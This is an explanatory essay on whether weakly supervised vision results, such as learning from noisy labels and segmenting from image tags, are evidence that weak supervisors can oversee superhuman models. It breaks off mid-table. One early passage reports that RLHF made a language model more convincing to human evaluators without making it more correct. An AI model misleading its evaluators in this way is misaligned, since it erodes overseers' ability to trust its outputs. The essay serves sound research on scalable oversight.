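# Weakly supervised vision results as evidence about supervising superhuman models

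## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Weakly supervised learning trains a model on labels that may be wrong, missing, or correct but too vague. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as the word "dog" for a photograph of one. Computer vision has long relied on weak labels because careful ones are expensive, and the trained model is often more accurate than its labels. Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, find this encouraging. They reason that if an image model can do better than its poor labels, a system more capable than any person might do better than poor human supervision.

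### Why supervision gets harder as models improve

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's outputs and training makes the kinds they rated highly more likely. This requires raters who can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, but the raters' judgments would still be used in training, including the mistaken ones.

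A milder version of the problem has already turned up in experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers they judged correct, went up by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. They would probably have caught more errors with a whole afternoon, whereas the worrying case is a rater whom no amount of time would help.

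There are reasons to expect that case to become more common. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges, and that AI systems make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers may struggle to spot. *Trust Functions* (2026) says that we can no longer assume people can supply reliable supervision as language models approach and sometimes pass human performance on complex tasks.

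### The weak-to-strong set-up

In 2023 nobody could observe people supervising a broadly superhuman model, so Burns and colleagues used a small model as the supervisor and studied what a much larger model learned from it.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text or images. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage that adjusts the model's internal weights for one task. To train a linear probe, researchers freeze the model, record its internal activations for each example, and fit a simple classifier to them. Because the probe cannot change the model, its accuracy roughly indicates how much information about the task the model already had in usable form. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues got an average accuracy of 72% from probes and 82% from fine-tuning, using correct labels for both.

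Their experiment has three steps.

1. Make the weak supervisor. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, meaning the answers against which they score every model and which they take to be correct. The small model then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. Train the strong student. They fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the small model's labels, mistakes and all.
3. Find the strong ceiling. They fine-tune the same larger model on ground truth instead, and record its score.

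Weak-to-strong generalization is what they call it when the student scores higher than the supervisor whose labels trained it. To say how much higher, they use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor score)

Suppose a small model correctly names the species in 60% of bird photographs. A larger model trained on the small model's labels gets 72% right. The same larger model trained on ground truth gets 90%, which is the ceiling. The PGR is (72 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.4. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The ratio doesn't show how big the gap was, so a supervisor at 88%, a student at 89% and a ceiling of 90% give a PGR of 0.5, even though the student improved on its supervisor by only one percentage point.

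With models from the GPT-4 family, the results varied a lot by task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, predicting which of several chatbot replies people will prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. This last figure deserves the most attention because reward modelling is the part of RLHF where human judgement enters. The team also tried an extra training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they differ from the supervisor's. For the widest gap between supervisor and student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. However, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement of the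 paper, reports that the method did not work on the chatbot preference data.

Researchers still use this set-up, which *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls a "workhorse" for studying supervision by less capable models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also uses a weak model in place of humans. Two researchers spent a week tuning known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. The copies' best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems.

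*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents that reached 0.97 had no access to the true labels but could send their predictions to a server and get a PGR back as many times as they liked. That is a sensible way to look for methods, but the supervisors of a superhuman system would have no such server. Burns and colleagues note that tasks people cannot evaluate will also lack the ground truth needed to train a ceiling.

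### Smart students and their advisors

The most attractive argument for optimism comes from a much older and smaller experiment. In Sana's podcast interview *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, Joel Hellermark asked the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton what would let AI go beyond existing human knowledge. In part of his answer, Hinton described training a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with half the training labels wrong. The wrong labels stay fixed, so the network never sees the same image again with a better label. After training, Hinton said, the network "gets down to 5% error or less", and "that's how smart students can be smarter than their advisor". In his analogy, the student decides that half of what the advisor says is rubbish and listens to the other half.

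Hinton was talking about what AI might come to know, and did not mention alignment. The published results are, if anything, better than his remark suggested. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), which Hinton co-authored, describes training a very simple network on 50,000 of the digits. The network's error on new images was 1.01% with correct labels, 2.29% with half the labels wrong, and 8.23% with 80% of them wrong. If the half-wrong labels count as a supervisor with 50% accuracy, the PGR is about 0.97.

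The step from this result to superhuman models looks short. A tiny network, with no pretraining and no hint about which labels were bad, reached less than 3% error after training on labels that were wrong half the time. Human supervisors will be right more often than that about most things. The models they supervise will be vastly more capable than a digit recogniser and will already have learned a great deal about the task. Burns and colleagues make this last point, arguing that a model that can write complicated code should intuitively also be able to judge whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the supervisor only has to draw out that skill rather than teach it. It seems, then, that such a model should do at least as well as the tiny network.

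### Two claims that the argument runs together

The argument starts from one claim and arrives at another.

- Claim (a): networks can outperform their labels.
- Claim (b): a student will correct the mistakes its supervisor makes for lack of ability, when nobody better taught the student and nobody can score it.

The digit experiment is enough to show that claim (a) is true. Claim (b) is the one that matters for superhuman models, and the experiment meets only one of its three conditions, which is that the network had no better teacher than the spoiled labels. The errors in those labels did not come from a lack of ability, because the researchers introduced them at random into correct labels. The researchers also scored the network against correct answers at the end. Guan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's accuracy does not limit the network "provided the teacher's errors are random".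 Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but a supervisor who cannot tell two things apart gets them wrong in the same way each time, and the student may learn to do the same.

A PGR does not separate the two claims. The small model's 400 errors on the bird photos could be 200 random slips and 200 errors caused by an inability to tell two kinds of warbler apart. A student that corrected 120 slips and no warbler errors would have a PGR of 0.4, and so would a student that corrected 120 warbler errors and no slips, as long as neither added errors of its own. Only the second student would have done anything like what (b) describes.

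The words "nobody better taught the student" are in (b) because good human answers can reach a model through its pretraining data, whatever the weak labels are like. A forum essay that shares the Burns paper's title, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), argues that if the method works by drawing out behaviour already in the pretraining data, its ceiling should be roughly the best performance in that data, which in many fields means top human performance. Getting beyond that would need some other explanation. The essay allows for one, since today's network designs seem to have useful tendencies that do not come from human examples.

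### When a result counts as evidence

A result supports (b) only if it is more likely when (b) is true than when (b) is false. Philosophers call the general rule the law of likelihood. James Hawthorne's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, measures the strength of the evidence by the ratio of the two probabilities, regardless of their absolute size.

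Take someone who gives (b) a 30% chance and then hears about one of four experiments. All the numbers are invented.

| Experiment | Chance of this result if (b) is true | Chance if (b) is false | Ratio | Belief in (b) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 1 | 30% |
| B | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 34% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% |
| D | 3% | 1% | 3 | 56% |

Experiment A may be impressive, and its result may be almost certain if (b) is true, but the result was just as likely if (b) is false, so belief in (b) stays at 30%. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a simple example in *What is Evidence?* (2007): a machine that beeps when you enter the winning lottery numbers is no help if it also beeps for the losing ones. Hardly anyone would have expected the result of Experiment D, yet it is exactly as strong as evidence as the result of C. Experiment B's success is weak evidence for (b), but its failure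 would have lowered belief in (b) from 30% to about 10%. An experiment can therefore be well worth running even when its success would prove little.

The digit result belongs close to row A. Random errors average out whether or not students can correct a supervisor's incompetence, so we would expect a low error rate either way. For someone who seriously doubted (a), the result does remove one reason to doubt (b), because (b) would also be false if networks could never beat their labels. But once a person accepts (a), another demonstration of it does not make (b) more likely, however low the error rate.

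No one can measure the probabilities in these columns, and two reasonable people could fill them in differently. Strict likelihoodists, the statisticians who want to report only ratios of this kind, would refuse to fill them in for a claim as loose as (b). Filling them in is still useful, mainly because one column requires an estimate that enthusiastic readers tend to skip, of how likely this result was if (b) is false.

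The experiments of Burns and colleagues do better on this test than the digits do, because a small model's mistakes come from its size, which is much closer to a lack of ability than a random swap is. The team called the set-up a "simple analogy" that removes a main weakness of earlier work but leaves important differences from the real problem. They found the results highly encouraging, and also read them as evidence that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They warned that some of the remaining differences could make their scores look too good. In the table's terms, such a difference raises the chance of a good score when (b) is false, by an amount that depends a good deal on what was wrong with the labels.

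## Identifying what is wrong with the labels

The computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou, in *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018), divides weak supervision into three types:

- Incomplete supervision: only some of the training examples have labels.
- Inexact supervision: the labels are correct but coarse, such as one word for a whole photograph when the model should find every object in it.
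- Inaccurate supervision: some of the labels are wrong.

Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, still define the field with the same three adjectives.

Zhou's category of inaccurate supervision includes supervisors who aren't capable of the task, but it also covers many others. Zhou's examples of inaccurate supervision are a careless or weary annotator and images that are difficult to categorise. In crowdsourcing, where researchers pay large numbers of strangers to label images online, Zhou mentions spammers who answer almost at random, adversaries who answer wrongly on purpose, and tasks that are too difficult for many of the workers. The category therefore doesn't separate annotators who only need rest from those who can't do the task.

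Specialists in label noise, their name for wrong labels, have finer categories. In *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, Frénay and Kabán (2014) sort errors by whether their probability depends on nothing, on the true class, or on both the true class and the example's features. Errors from incompetence belong in the last category, but so do many errors from tiredness, since tired people probably slip most often on the hard images. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, groups errors that depend on features with those that depend on the class, and keeps a separate category for labels that an adversary chooses. Both schemes sort errors by their statistics, which is useful for proving theorems but doesn't show whether the labeller could have done better.

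### Three kinds of label, defined

Let x be an image, y the correct answer for it, and w the label it gets.

- **Coarse label:** w = g(y), where g gives the same label for at least two different answers. If g turns both "husky" and "wolf" into "canine", the label is never wrong, but it doesn't say which animal is in the picture.
- **Noisy label:** w is the true answer after a random swap. For uniform label noise with K possible answers and an error rate of ε, w is correct with probability 1 − ε, and is each of the K − 1 wrong answers with probability ε/(K − 1). Once we know y, looking at the image tells us nothing more about w.
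- **Less competent judge's label:** w = h(φ(x)), where φ(x) stands for the features of the image that the judge can perceive and h is the judge's rule for turning them into an answer. The judge is less competent if φ leaves out something that the correct answer depends on.

If two images have different correct answers but look the same to the judge, the judge must give them the same label, so at least one label will be wrong whatever rule the judge uses. Two images may look the same to a judge who misses a visible difference between them. For example, a novice and a vet can look at the same photograph, and only the vet will notice how the animal carries its tail.

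Under the third definition, chance plays no part in which labels are wrong. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) make this point about weaker models that label data for stronger ones in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. No outside process corrupts the labels, and a given input either gets the wrong label or it doesn't. They doubt that even "instance-dependent noise", the usual term for errors whose probability varies from one example to the next, is a good description when the probability is always 0 or 1. Human judges also make occasional mistakes by chance, so their labels are a mixture of the second and third kinds.

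Researchers can produce something like the third kind on purpose. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) presents a way to generate label errors by degrading the images, for example by covering part of the picture or blurring it, and the blur is almost a literal φ.

### A thousand photographs

Suppose we have 1,000 photographs, 250 each of huskies, wolves, house cats and lynxes, and we want a model that names the animal in each. All the wolves and 200 of the huskies are standing in snow. The other 50 huskies are on grass.

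One labeller writes only "canine" or "feline". A second is correct 80% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the three wrong animals. A third can tell a cat from a lynx but not a husky from a wolf, and so labels any canine in snow a wolf and any other canine a husky.

| Photographs | Coarse labels | Uniform label noise (on average) | Less competent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 huskies in snow | 200 "canine" | 160 "husky", 40 wrong | 200 "wolf" |
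| 50 huskies on grass | 50 "canine" | 40 "husky", 10 wrong | 50 "husky" |
| 250 wolves in snow | 250 "canine" | 200 "wolf", 50 wrong | 250 "wolf" |
| 250 house cats | 250 "feline" | 200 "cat", 50 wrong | 250 "cat" |
| 250 lynxes | 250 "feline" | 200 "lynx", 50 wrong | 250 "lynx" |
| Wrong labels in total | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Wolves outnumber huskies 250 to 200 among the canines in snow, so "wolf" is the best guess for a judge who can't tell them apart. The judge's labels and the noisy labels are both 80% accurate, but a student that learns the most common label for huskies in snow learns the right one only from the noisy labels. The judge labels all 200 of those huskies "wolf", so a student trained on the judge's labels learns "wolf".

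Li and Cai's *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a mathematical example of the same thing. The supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when it can't represent the supervisors' largest error, because it then filters that error out.

Some theories of learning from imperfect labels make assumptions that rule out the husky judge. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) allows the error rate to depend on the image, but requires the label to carry some information about the truth for every image. The judge labels every canine in snow "wolf", so its label for those images carries no information about which of the two animals is there. Lang and colleagues' theory of weaker teachers assumes that the teacher is wrong on fewer than half the examples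 of each class, but the judge is wrong on 80% of the huskies.

### Four questions for telling them apart

Nobody publishes a dataset with its φ attached, so in practice we have to work out the kind of label from other signs. Four questions help:

1. Does the labeller know the full answer?
2. Would more time or money correct the label?
3. Do the mistakes of independent labellers cancel out?
4. Can someone predict the mistake from the image?

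Someone who labels a picture of a husky "canine" would usually write "husky" if asked for the breed. Most noisy labels also come from people who knew the right answer or would have seen it on a second look. The judge of a superhuman model doesn't know the right answer and could still get it wrong after a long look, like someone who studies a picture of a husky in the snow for hours and still labels it "wolf".

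Money is a less clear test than time, because it can also pay for a different labeller. *Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) gives the example of medical images, where doctors know more than medical students but cost more. A hospital whose students misread scans can pay a specialist, but there is no specialist to pay when the model is more capable than everyone. So when we ask whether more money would improve a vision dataset's labels, we should imagine spending it on the people who made them.

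Suppose that three people label each of the thousand photographs and the majority wins. If each of them makes independent, uniform errors 20% of the time, some of the mistakes cancel and the number of wrong labels falls from 200 to about 83. The number stays at 200 if all three go by the snow, because they make the same mistakes.

Real annotators fall somewhere in between. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had three crowd workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Single workers were wrong on 17% to 18% of the images, and the majority was wrong on 9.03%. If the mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, the majority would have been wrong on only about 6%. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images, but all three were right on only 59.79%.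 That leaves about 240 images to which they all gave the same wrong label, where independent, uniform errors would lead us to expect about three. (In a few of these the workers may have been right and the official answer wrong.)

Li and Cai show that disagreements among supervisors reveal only how their errors differ, so they can't reveal an error that all the supervisors share. Labellers can therefore all agree and still be wrong, and adding more of them doesn't necessarily help.

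The husky judge's mistakes can be predicted from the background, but nothing in an image helps predict the mistakes that uniform label noise introduces. Wei and colleagues found clear patterns in how people mislabelled CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Workers mislabelled about 20% of the snakes and worms as each other, and did much the same with foxes and wolves. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the label that workers chose most often was wrong, as it is for the huskies. The pictures are only 32 pixels across, so workers probably made many of these mistakes because they couldn't see enough detail.

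Predictable mistakes don't always come from a lack of ability. An annotator who has misread the instructions will repeat the same error until somebody explains them. Three signs together identify a less competent labeller: they don't know the answer, more time wouldn't help, and their mistakes follow a pattern that similar labellers share.

### Sorting the familiar sources

The answers below are for typical cases, and a particular dataset may differ.

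| Source of labels | Does the labeller know the full answer? | Would more time or money help? | Do mistakes cancel? | Are mistakes predictable from the image? | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tags, such as "dog" | Yes | Yes, for drawing an outline | Few to cancel | The label lacks detail but is rarely wrong | Coarse |
| Scribbles on part of an object | Yes | Yes, for finishing the outline | Few to cancel | Same as for tags | Coarse, and incomplete |
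| Hashtags | Usually | Yes | Partly | Partly | Coarse, with some noise |
| Web-search labels | Often nobody judged the image | Yes, for checking | Partly | Partly | Noisy, with some pattern |
| Crowd workers | Usually | Often | Partly | Partly | Noisy, with some less competent judging |
| Radiologists' grades | Not always | Sometimes | Partly | Partly | Less competent judge on the hardest scans |
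| A smaller model | No, where it errs | Only by replacing the model | Not if the models share blind spots | Yes | Less competent judge |

Tags and scribbles are the simplest cases. *Progress in weakly supervised learning for visual understanding*, a survey of the field, presents weak supervision as a way to reduce the cost of annotation. That makes sense when the annotators could have given the full answer. Hashtags are more complicated. Robinson and colleagues point out that people tag what they were paying attention to, so a photograph tagged #dog may also have children in it.

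Labels from the web can be wrong very often. Wei and colleagues list an estimated error rate of 38% for Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures. Someone who knows clothes could correct many of those errors by looking at the pictures. In radiology, it is harder to tell whether an expert could correct the errors. *Model-agnostic information transfer* uses medical diagnosis as its standard example of errors that depend on the individual image. A second reading will catch a shadow that the first radiologist overlooked, but it won't help with a tumour that no radiologist can recognise on a scan.

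The smaller model, which Burns and colleagues used, is the only source in the table that is clearly a less competent judge. Several of the others produce a mixture of errors, like the random slips and warbler errors in the bird example.

### How "weak" came to cover all of them

Zhou calls weakly supervised learning an umbrella term for many kinds of study, which are linked by the expense of careful labels. To someone trying to save money, it matters little whether a cheap label is vague or wrong. "Weak" describes the supervision, which a bigger budget would usually strengthen.

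In the weak-to-strong experiments, "weak" means that the supervisor lacks ability. Burns and colleagues call their problem "a special type of weakly supervised learning", but they say the errors in their labels are "much harder to address than uniform label noise" because the errors depend on the example. They also describe the problem as a particularly difficult kind of debiasing. Most debiasing methods start from a known bias, such as worse performance on a minority group, whereas here nobody has a list of what the weak model gets wrong. A reader who remembers only the similarity between the two fields will therefore overestimate how much the older results prove.

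The different kinds of weak label are still worth studying together. Zhou notes that they often occur at the same time, so a method that works for only one may be of little practical use. Methods developed for one kind can also help with another. For example, the confidence term that helped so much on the language tasks closely resembles an older technique for learning from partly labelled data.

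Robinson and colleagues provide the best theoretical reason. They assume a large set of images with weak labels of almost any sort and a small set with correct labels, which they call strong labels. A network first develops internal features by learning to predict the weak labels. A second model then uses the strong labels to learn how those features relate to the correct answers. The proof requires, roughly, that some set of features is good for predicting the weak labels and also useful for predicting the correct ones. It doesn't depend on why the weak labels fall short.

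They measure the benefit by how fast the error falls as the number of strong labels, n, grows. If the error is proportional to 1/n^γ, halving it takes four times as many strong labels when γ is 0.5 but only twice as many when γ is 1. On CIFAR-10, they compared two sets of weak labels, both about 90% accurate. One came from a separate network whose mistakes depended on the image, and the other from random swaps. Adding the network's labels raised γ from 0.46 to 0.97, while adding the randomly swapped ones raised it from 0.45 to 0.81. Coarse labels also helped, with labels for 20 broad categories raising γ from 0.45 to 0.70 on CIFAR-100.

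In this experiment, mistakes with a pattern did no more harm than random ones, which someone could fairly cite as a reason to treat all weak labels alike. But the method needs strong labels. With a few dozen correctly labelled huskies in snow, a student could learn that the judge's "wolf" sometimes means "husky", as long as the student's features still distinguish the two animals. Claim (b) is about tasks for which nobody can supply even a few dozen correct labels.

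## Coarse labels: where weakly supervised segmentation gets its detail

The label "dog" is correct for a photograph of a dog on a lawn, but it doesn't show which pixels are dog and which are grass. Researchers can still use labels like this to train a model that outlines the dog nearly as well as a model trained on hand-drawn outlines. The model's outlines are far more detailed than its labels, and whether this supports claim (b) depends on where the extra detail comes from.

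### A class for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "dog", "sofa" or "background", to every pixel of an image. The result is called a mask, and drawing one by hand is slow. *Enhancing Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Multi-modal Foundation Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Niu and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of more than 28,000 hours for drawing the masks for the 164,000 images in MS COCO, a standard dataset with 80 object classes.

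The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, we count the pixels that both the model and the ground truth assign to it, and divide by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Suppose a photograph has 1,000 pixels and a dog covers 200 of them. A model marks 150 pixels as dog, of which 120 are dog and 30 are grass.

- Dog: 120 / (200 + 150 − 120) = 120 / 230, or 52.2%
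- Background: 770 / (800 + 850 − 770) = 770 / 880, or 87.5%

The average over the classes is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), here 69.8%. The model labelled 89% of the pixels correctly, but mIoU is stricter because a small dog counts as much as a large lawn. Benchmarks add up the pixel counts over all their test images before dividing. Segmentation scores below are mIoU unless otherwise noted.

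### From tags to masks

*Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Image-Level Labels*, a survey by Chen and Sun (2023; published in ACM Computing Surveys in 2025), describes the standard five-step method for learning segmentation from tags.

1. Train a classifier on the tags, so that it can predict which classes are present in a whole photograph.
2. Compute a class activation map for each tag. The map shows how much each part of the photograph contributed to the classifier's prediction.
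3. Refine the map, for example by spreading its high values to neighbouring pixels that look similar.
4. Turn the map into a pseudo-mask. Each pixel gets the tag with the highest value there, or "background" if no value reaches a cut-off. A pseudo-mask is a type of pseudo-label, which is a label that one model produces and researchers then use for training.
5. Train a segmenter on the pseudo-masks as though people had drawn them. The finished segmenter works on new photographs that have no tags.

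The second step is the surprising one, because it finds a location that nobody supplied. The classifier divides an image x into a grid and computes a list of features, f_p(x), at each position p. To get a score for class k, it averages these lists over the grid and multiplies the average by a list of weights, w_k. The activation map leaves out the averaging:

A_k(p) = w_k · f_p(x)

CAM_k(p) = max(0, A_k(p)) / M_k

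M_k is the largest value of A_k in the image, so the map runs from 0 to 1. Apart from any constant term, the classifier's score for the class is the average of A_k(p) over the grid, so A_k(p) is position p's contribution to the score.

Suppose A_k for "dog" is 8 on the head, 2 on the body and −1 on the grass. The map values are then 1, 0.25 and 0. With a cut-off of 0.3, the pseudo-mask covers the head but not the body.

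This very common error is called partial activation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show an elephant whose map covers mainly the head, face and tail. They explain that classifiers are trained only to tell classes apart, which doesn't require the whole animal. They also show the opposite error, false activation, in which the map for "train" spreads onto the rails. Rails appear in so many photographs of trains that they help predict the tag.

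Researchers began using activation maps for segmentation in 2016 and have spent much of the time since then trying to make them more complete. One early method erased the part of the picture that the map had highlighted and ran the classifier again, so that the new map had to highlight another part.

Points, scribbles and boxes give a location, so methods that use them can skip the classifier and its map. A point gives the class of one pixel, a scribble gives the class of a line of pixels, and a box rules out every pixel outside it. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) reports scores of 69.0% with points, 75.9% with scribbles and 76.3% with boxes on PASCAL VOC 2012. That benchmark has 20 object classes and is older and easier than COCO.

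### How close the scores come to full supervision

Many recent methods use one of two large pretrained models. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with text by training on 400 million captioned images. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) draws a mask over whatever object a user points to or puts a box around, but doesn't name the object. SAM learned from more than a billion masks on 11 million images.

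These are validation scores from Chen and Sun's survey.

| Method | Help beyond the tags | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI | No CLIP or SAM | 74.1% | 45.4% |
| CLIP-ES | CLIP | 71.1% | 45.4% |
| WeCLIP | CLIP | 76.4% | 47.1% |
| SAM with the correct tags | SAM and an object detector | 72.7% | 50.8% |
| SAM with predicted tags | SAM, an object detector and a tagging model | 74.0% | 54.6% |
| Full supervision | Hand-drawn masks | 75.3% | 53.5% |

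The tag-only method scores 1.2 points below full supervision on VOC and 8.1 points below it on COCO, where the scenes are more complicated. Two of the assisted scores are higher than the fully supervised score, but the rows don't all use the same network. WeCLIP uses a newer network than the full-supervision row, and SAM with predicted tags doesn't train a segmenter at all. Only CLIP-ES and SAM with the correct tags are directly comparable to full supervision, and both score below it.

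Scores have risen since the survey. *DiCLIP* (2026) reports 78.8% on VOC and 48.7% on COCO using CLIP. *CRF Loss is How Networks Should Learn Boundaries in Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (Li and Boykov, 2026) reports 81.1% and 56.5% using SAM and DINOv3, a recent pretrained network. The second paper's scores are above the 75.3% and 53.5% in the table, but DINOv3 would presumably also improve results with hand-drawn masks.

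### What SAM adds to points and scribbles

Semantic segmentation gives three people standing together the same label, "person", whereas SAM treats each of them as a separate object, or instance. In *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026), Das, Kukleva and colleagues studied how to use SAM's ability to separate instances when the labels are points, scribbles or rough outlines.

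SeSAM uses SAM to expand points and scribbles into rough masks, then splits each class's mask into separate pieces, so that two people who aren't touching become two objects. It picks five points in each piece, mostly along the centre line, and gives them to SAM. SAM returns three masks, which may cover the whole object, a part of it or a smaller part. SeSAM looks for a mask that covers at least 30% of the rough one and lies at least 70% inside it. Finally, a segmenter trains on the original labels, the SAM masks and the confident predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself. Where these disagree, the original labels take priority, then SAM's masks, then the copy's predictions.

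The main tests used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The table shows the scores for one segmentation network, with estimated labelling times.

| Labels | Time per image | Labels alone | Labels given straight to SAM | SeSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 45 seconds | 51.8% | 51.0% | 58.5% |
| Scribbles | 2.2 minutes | 62.6% | 24.2% | 71.5% |
| Rough outlines | 7 minutes | 65.2% | 42.4% | 69.9% |
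| Full masks | 90 minutes | 76.0% | – | – |

With scribbles, SeSAM reached 94% of the fully supervised score in about 2.4% of the labelling time (109 hours instead of 4,463). On VOC, using a different network, it reached 98% with scribbles and 95% with points. Without the extra steps, the masks SAM produced from scribbles were so poor that a segmenter trained on them did much worse than one trained on the scribbles alone.

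The scribble results are probably a little better than hand-drawn scribbles would give. A program generated the Cityscapes scribbles from the full masks, so they contain none of the mistakes a hurried annotator might make, and they include small objects that the people drawing rough outlines skipped.

### Where the outlines come from

Some of the detail comes from regularities in the images themselves. Neighbouring pixels of a similar colour usually belong to the same object, and DenseCRF, a popular refinement tool, uses this to move the edge of a mask to a visible edge in the picture. Other methods compare photographs. One in Chen and Sun's survey groups similar patches from all the pictures of a class, so that the heads, legs and bodies of sheep form separate groups, and uses all the groups to build a more complete map. Neither approach requires anyone to draw anything, but Li and Boykov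 point out that DenseCRF can replace a correct label with a wrong one where two different things have similar colours.

A second source is pretraining. Most of the networks in the survey were first trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CLIP learned from captions. Occasionally pretraining includes masks as well. The survey lists several VOC methods whose segmenters were pretrained on COCO, and *An Alternative to WSSS?* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) specifies that its own VOC segmenter was pretrained on COCO's ground-truth masks. A method can therefore use only tags on VOC but start from a network that has already learned from thousands of human-drawn masks.

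SAM is the most direct source of outlines. Sun and colleagues gave it the VOC tags through an object detector and got pseudo-masks that scored 88.3% on the training images, compared with 75.0% for the best earlier method they list. Their final segmenter scored 77.2%, compared with 77.7% with full supervision. But they say that SAM "does not qualify as a weakly-supervised approach", because its training included images with a label for every pixel. People helped guide how SAM's masks were produced, and its first training stage used public segmentation datasets that its developers didn't list. Sun and colleagues think COCO was probably not among them.

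Das and colleagues take a more relaxed view, arguing that SAM's labelling costs will pay for themselves if enough people use it for new tasks. That seems right to me about cost, since someone who wants to save money can reasonably ignore masks that somebody else has already paid for. But the stricter view seems right for testing whether a student can learn outlines from tags, because SAM's training data contained outlines. The same goes for *TAG* (2026), which adapts a later version, SAM 3, using only image-level labels.

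In *Segment Anything Model (SAM) Enhances Pseudo-Labels for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Chen, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested how much SAM adds to existing methods. They used SAM to improve the pseudo-masks of eleven methods and trained the same segmenter on both versions. The average VOC score rose from 68.6% to 70.9%, compared with 76.5% under full supervision, so SAM closed about 29% of the remaining gap. Without SAM, the methods already averaged about 90% of the fully supervised score, though some of them used CLIP or other outside models.

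### Settings chosen with the answers in view

Masks can also affect a weakly supervised result without being in the training data, because researchers use them to choose settings. Das and colleagues picked the number of points and the 30% and 70% thresholds by comparing SAM's masks with the true ones on the Cityscapes validation images, and they reported their scores on the same images. Li and Boykov kept the version of their segmenter that did best on validation data. Sun and colleagues noticed that VOC's annotators count the plates and food on a dining table as part of the table, so they added words such as "bowl" and "plate" to the prompt.

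This doesn't seem to have inflated the scores much. Li and Boykov's segmenter got 81.0% on VOC's separate test images and 81.1% on the validation images. Das and colleagues found that their settings also worked well on ADE20K, a different collection of scenes.

The settings can matter a lot, however. Li and Boykov's method uses the edges of SAM's masks as places where the class may change from one pixel to the next. With unmodified edges, the VOC score was 50.6%, and widening them by a few pixels raised it to 77.8%. Anyone looking at the output could probably have seen that the first version was bad, even without a set of masks to compare it with, because people are good at judging outlines. The supervisors in claim (b) don't have this check, because they can't judge the answers.

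### The annotator and the activation map

The simplest objection to using these results as evidence for (b) is that the person who wrote "dog" could have drawn the outline, given enough time. Training the segmenter on tags saves that person some work but doesn't make up for any lack of ability, so the result is close to Experiment A in the earlier table of invented experiments.

A better argument for the other side starts from the activation map. The segmenter learns from pseudo-masks rather than directly from the person, and the model that made them has blind spots. Extra time wouldn't help a classifier that responds only to the elephant's head, and anyone who knows about partial activation can predict the mistake from the picture. In these respects the map is much more like the husky judge than a busy annotator. If the segmenter still outlines the whole elephant, it has done better than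 a teacher that was unable to do so.

The comparison is imperfect because the correct tags still limit the errors. If a photograph is tagged only "train", its pseudo-mask may put the train in the wrong place but will never label any pixels as a bus. Still, this step is close enough to (b) that it's worth asking whether segmenters correct the map's errors or copy them.

### Do segmenters copy the errors?

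The scores in Chen and Sun's survey suggest that they don't copy all of them. The three rows below use the same segmentation network and ImageNet pretraining, so they differ mainly in the quality of the masks the network learned from. LPCAM is the tag-only method that groups patches of sheep.

| Source of the training masks | VOC: masks | VOC: segmenter | COCO: masks | COCO: segmenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
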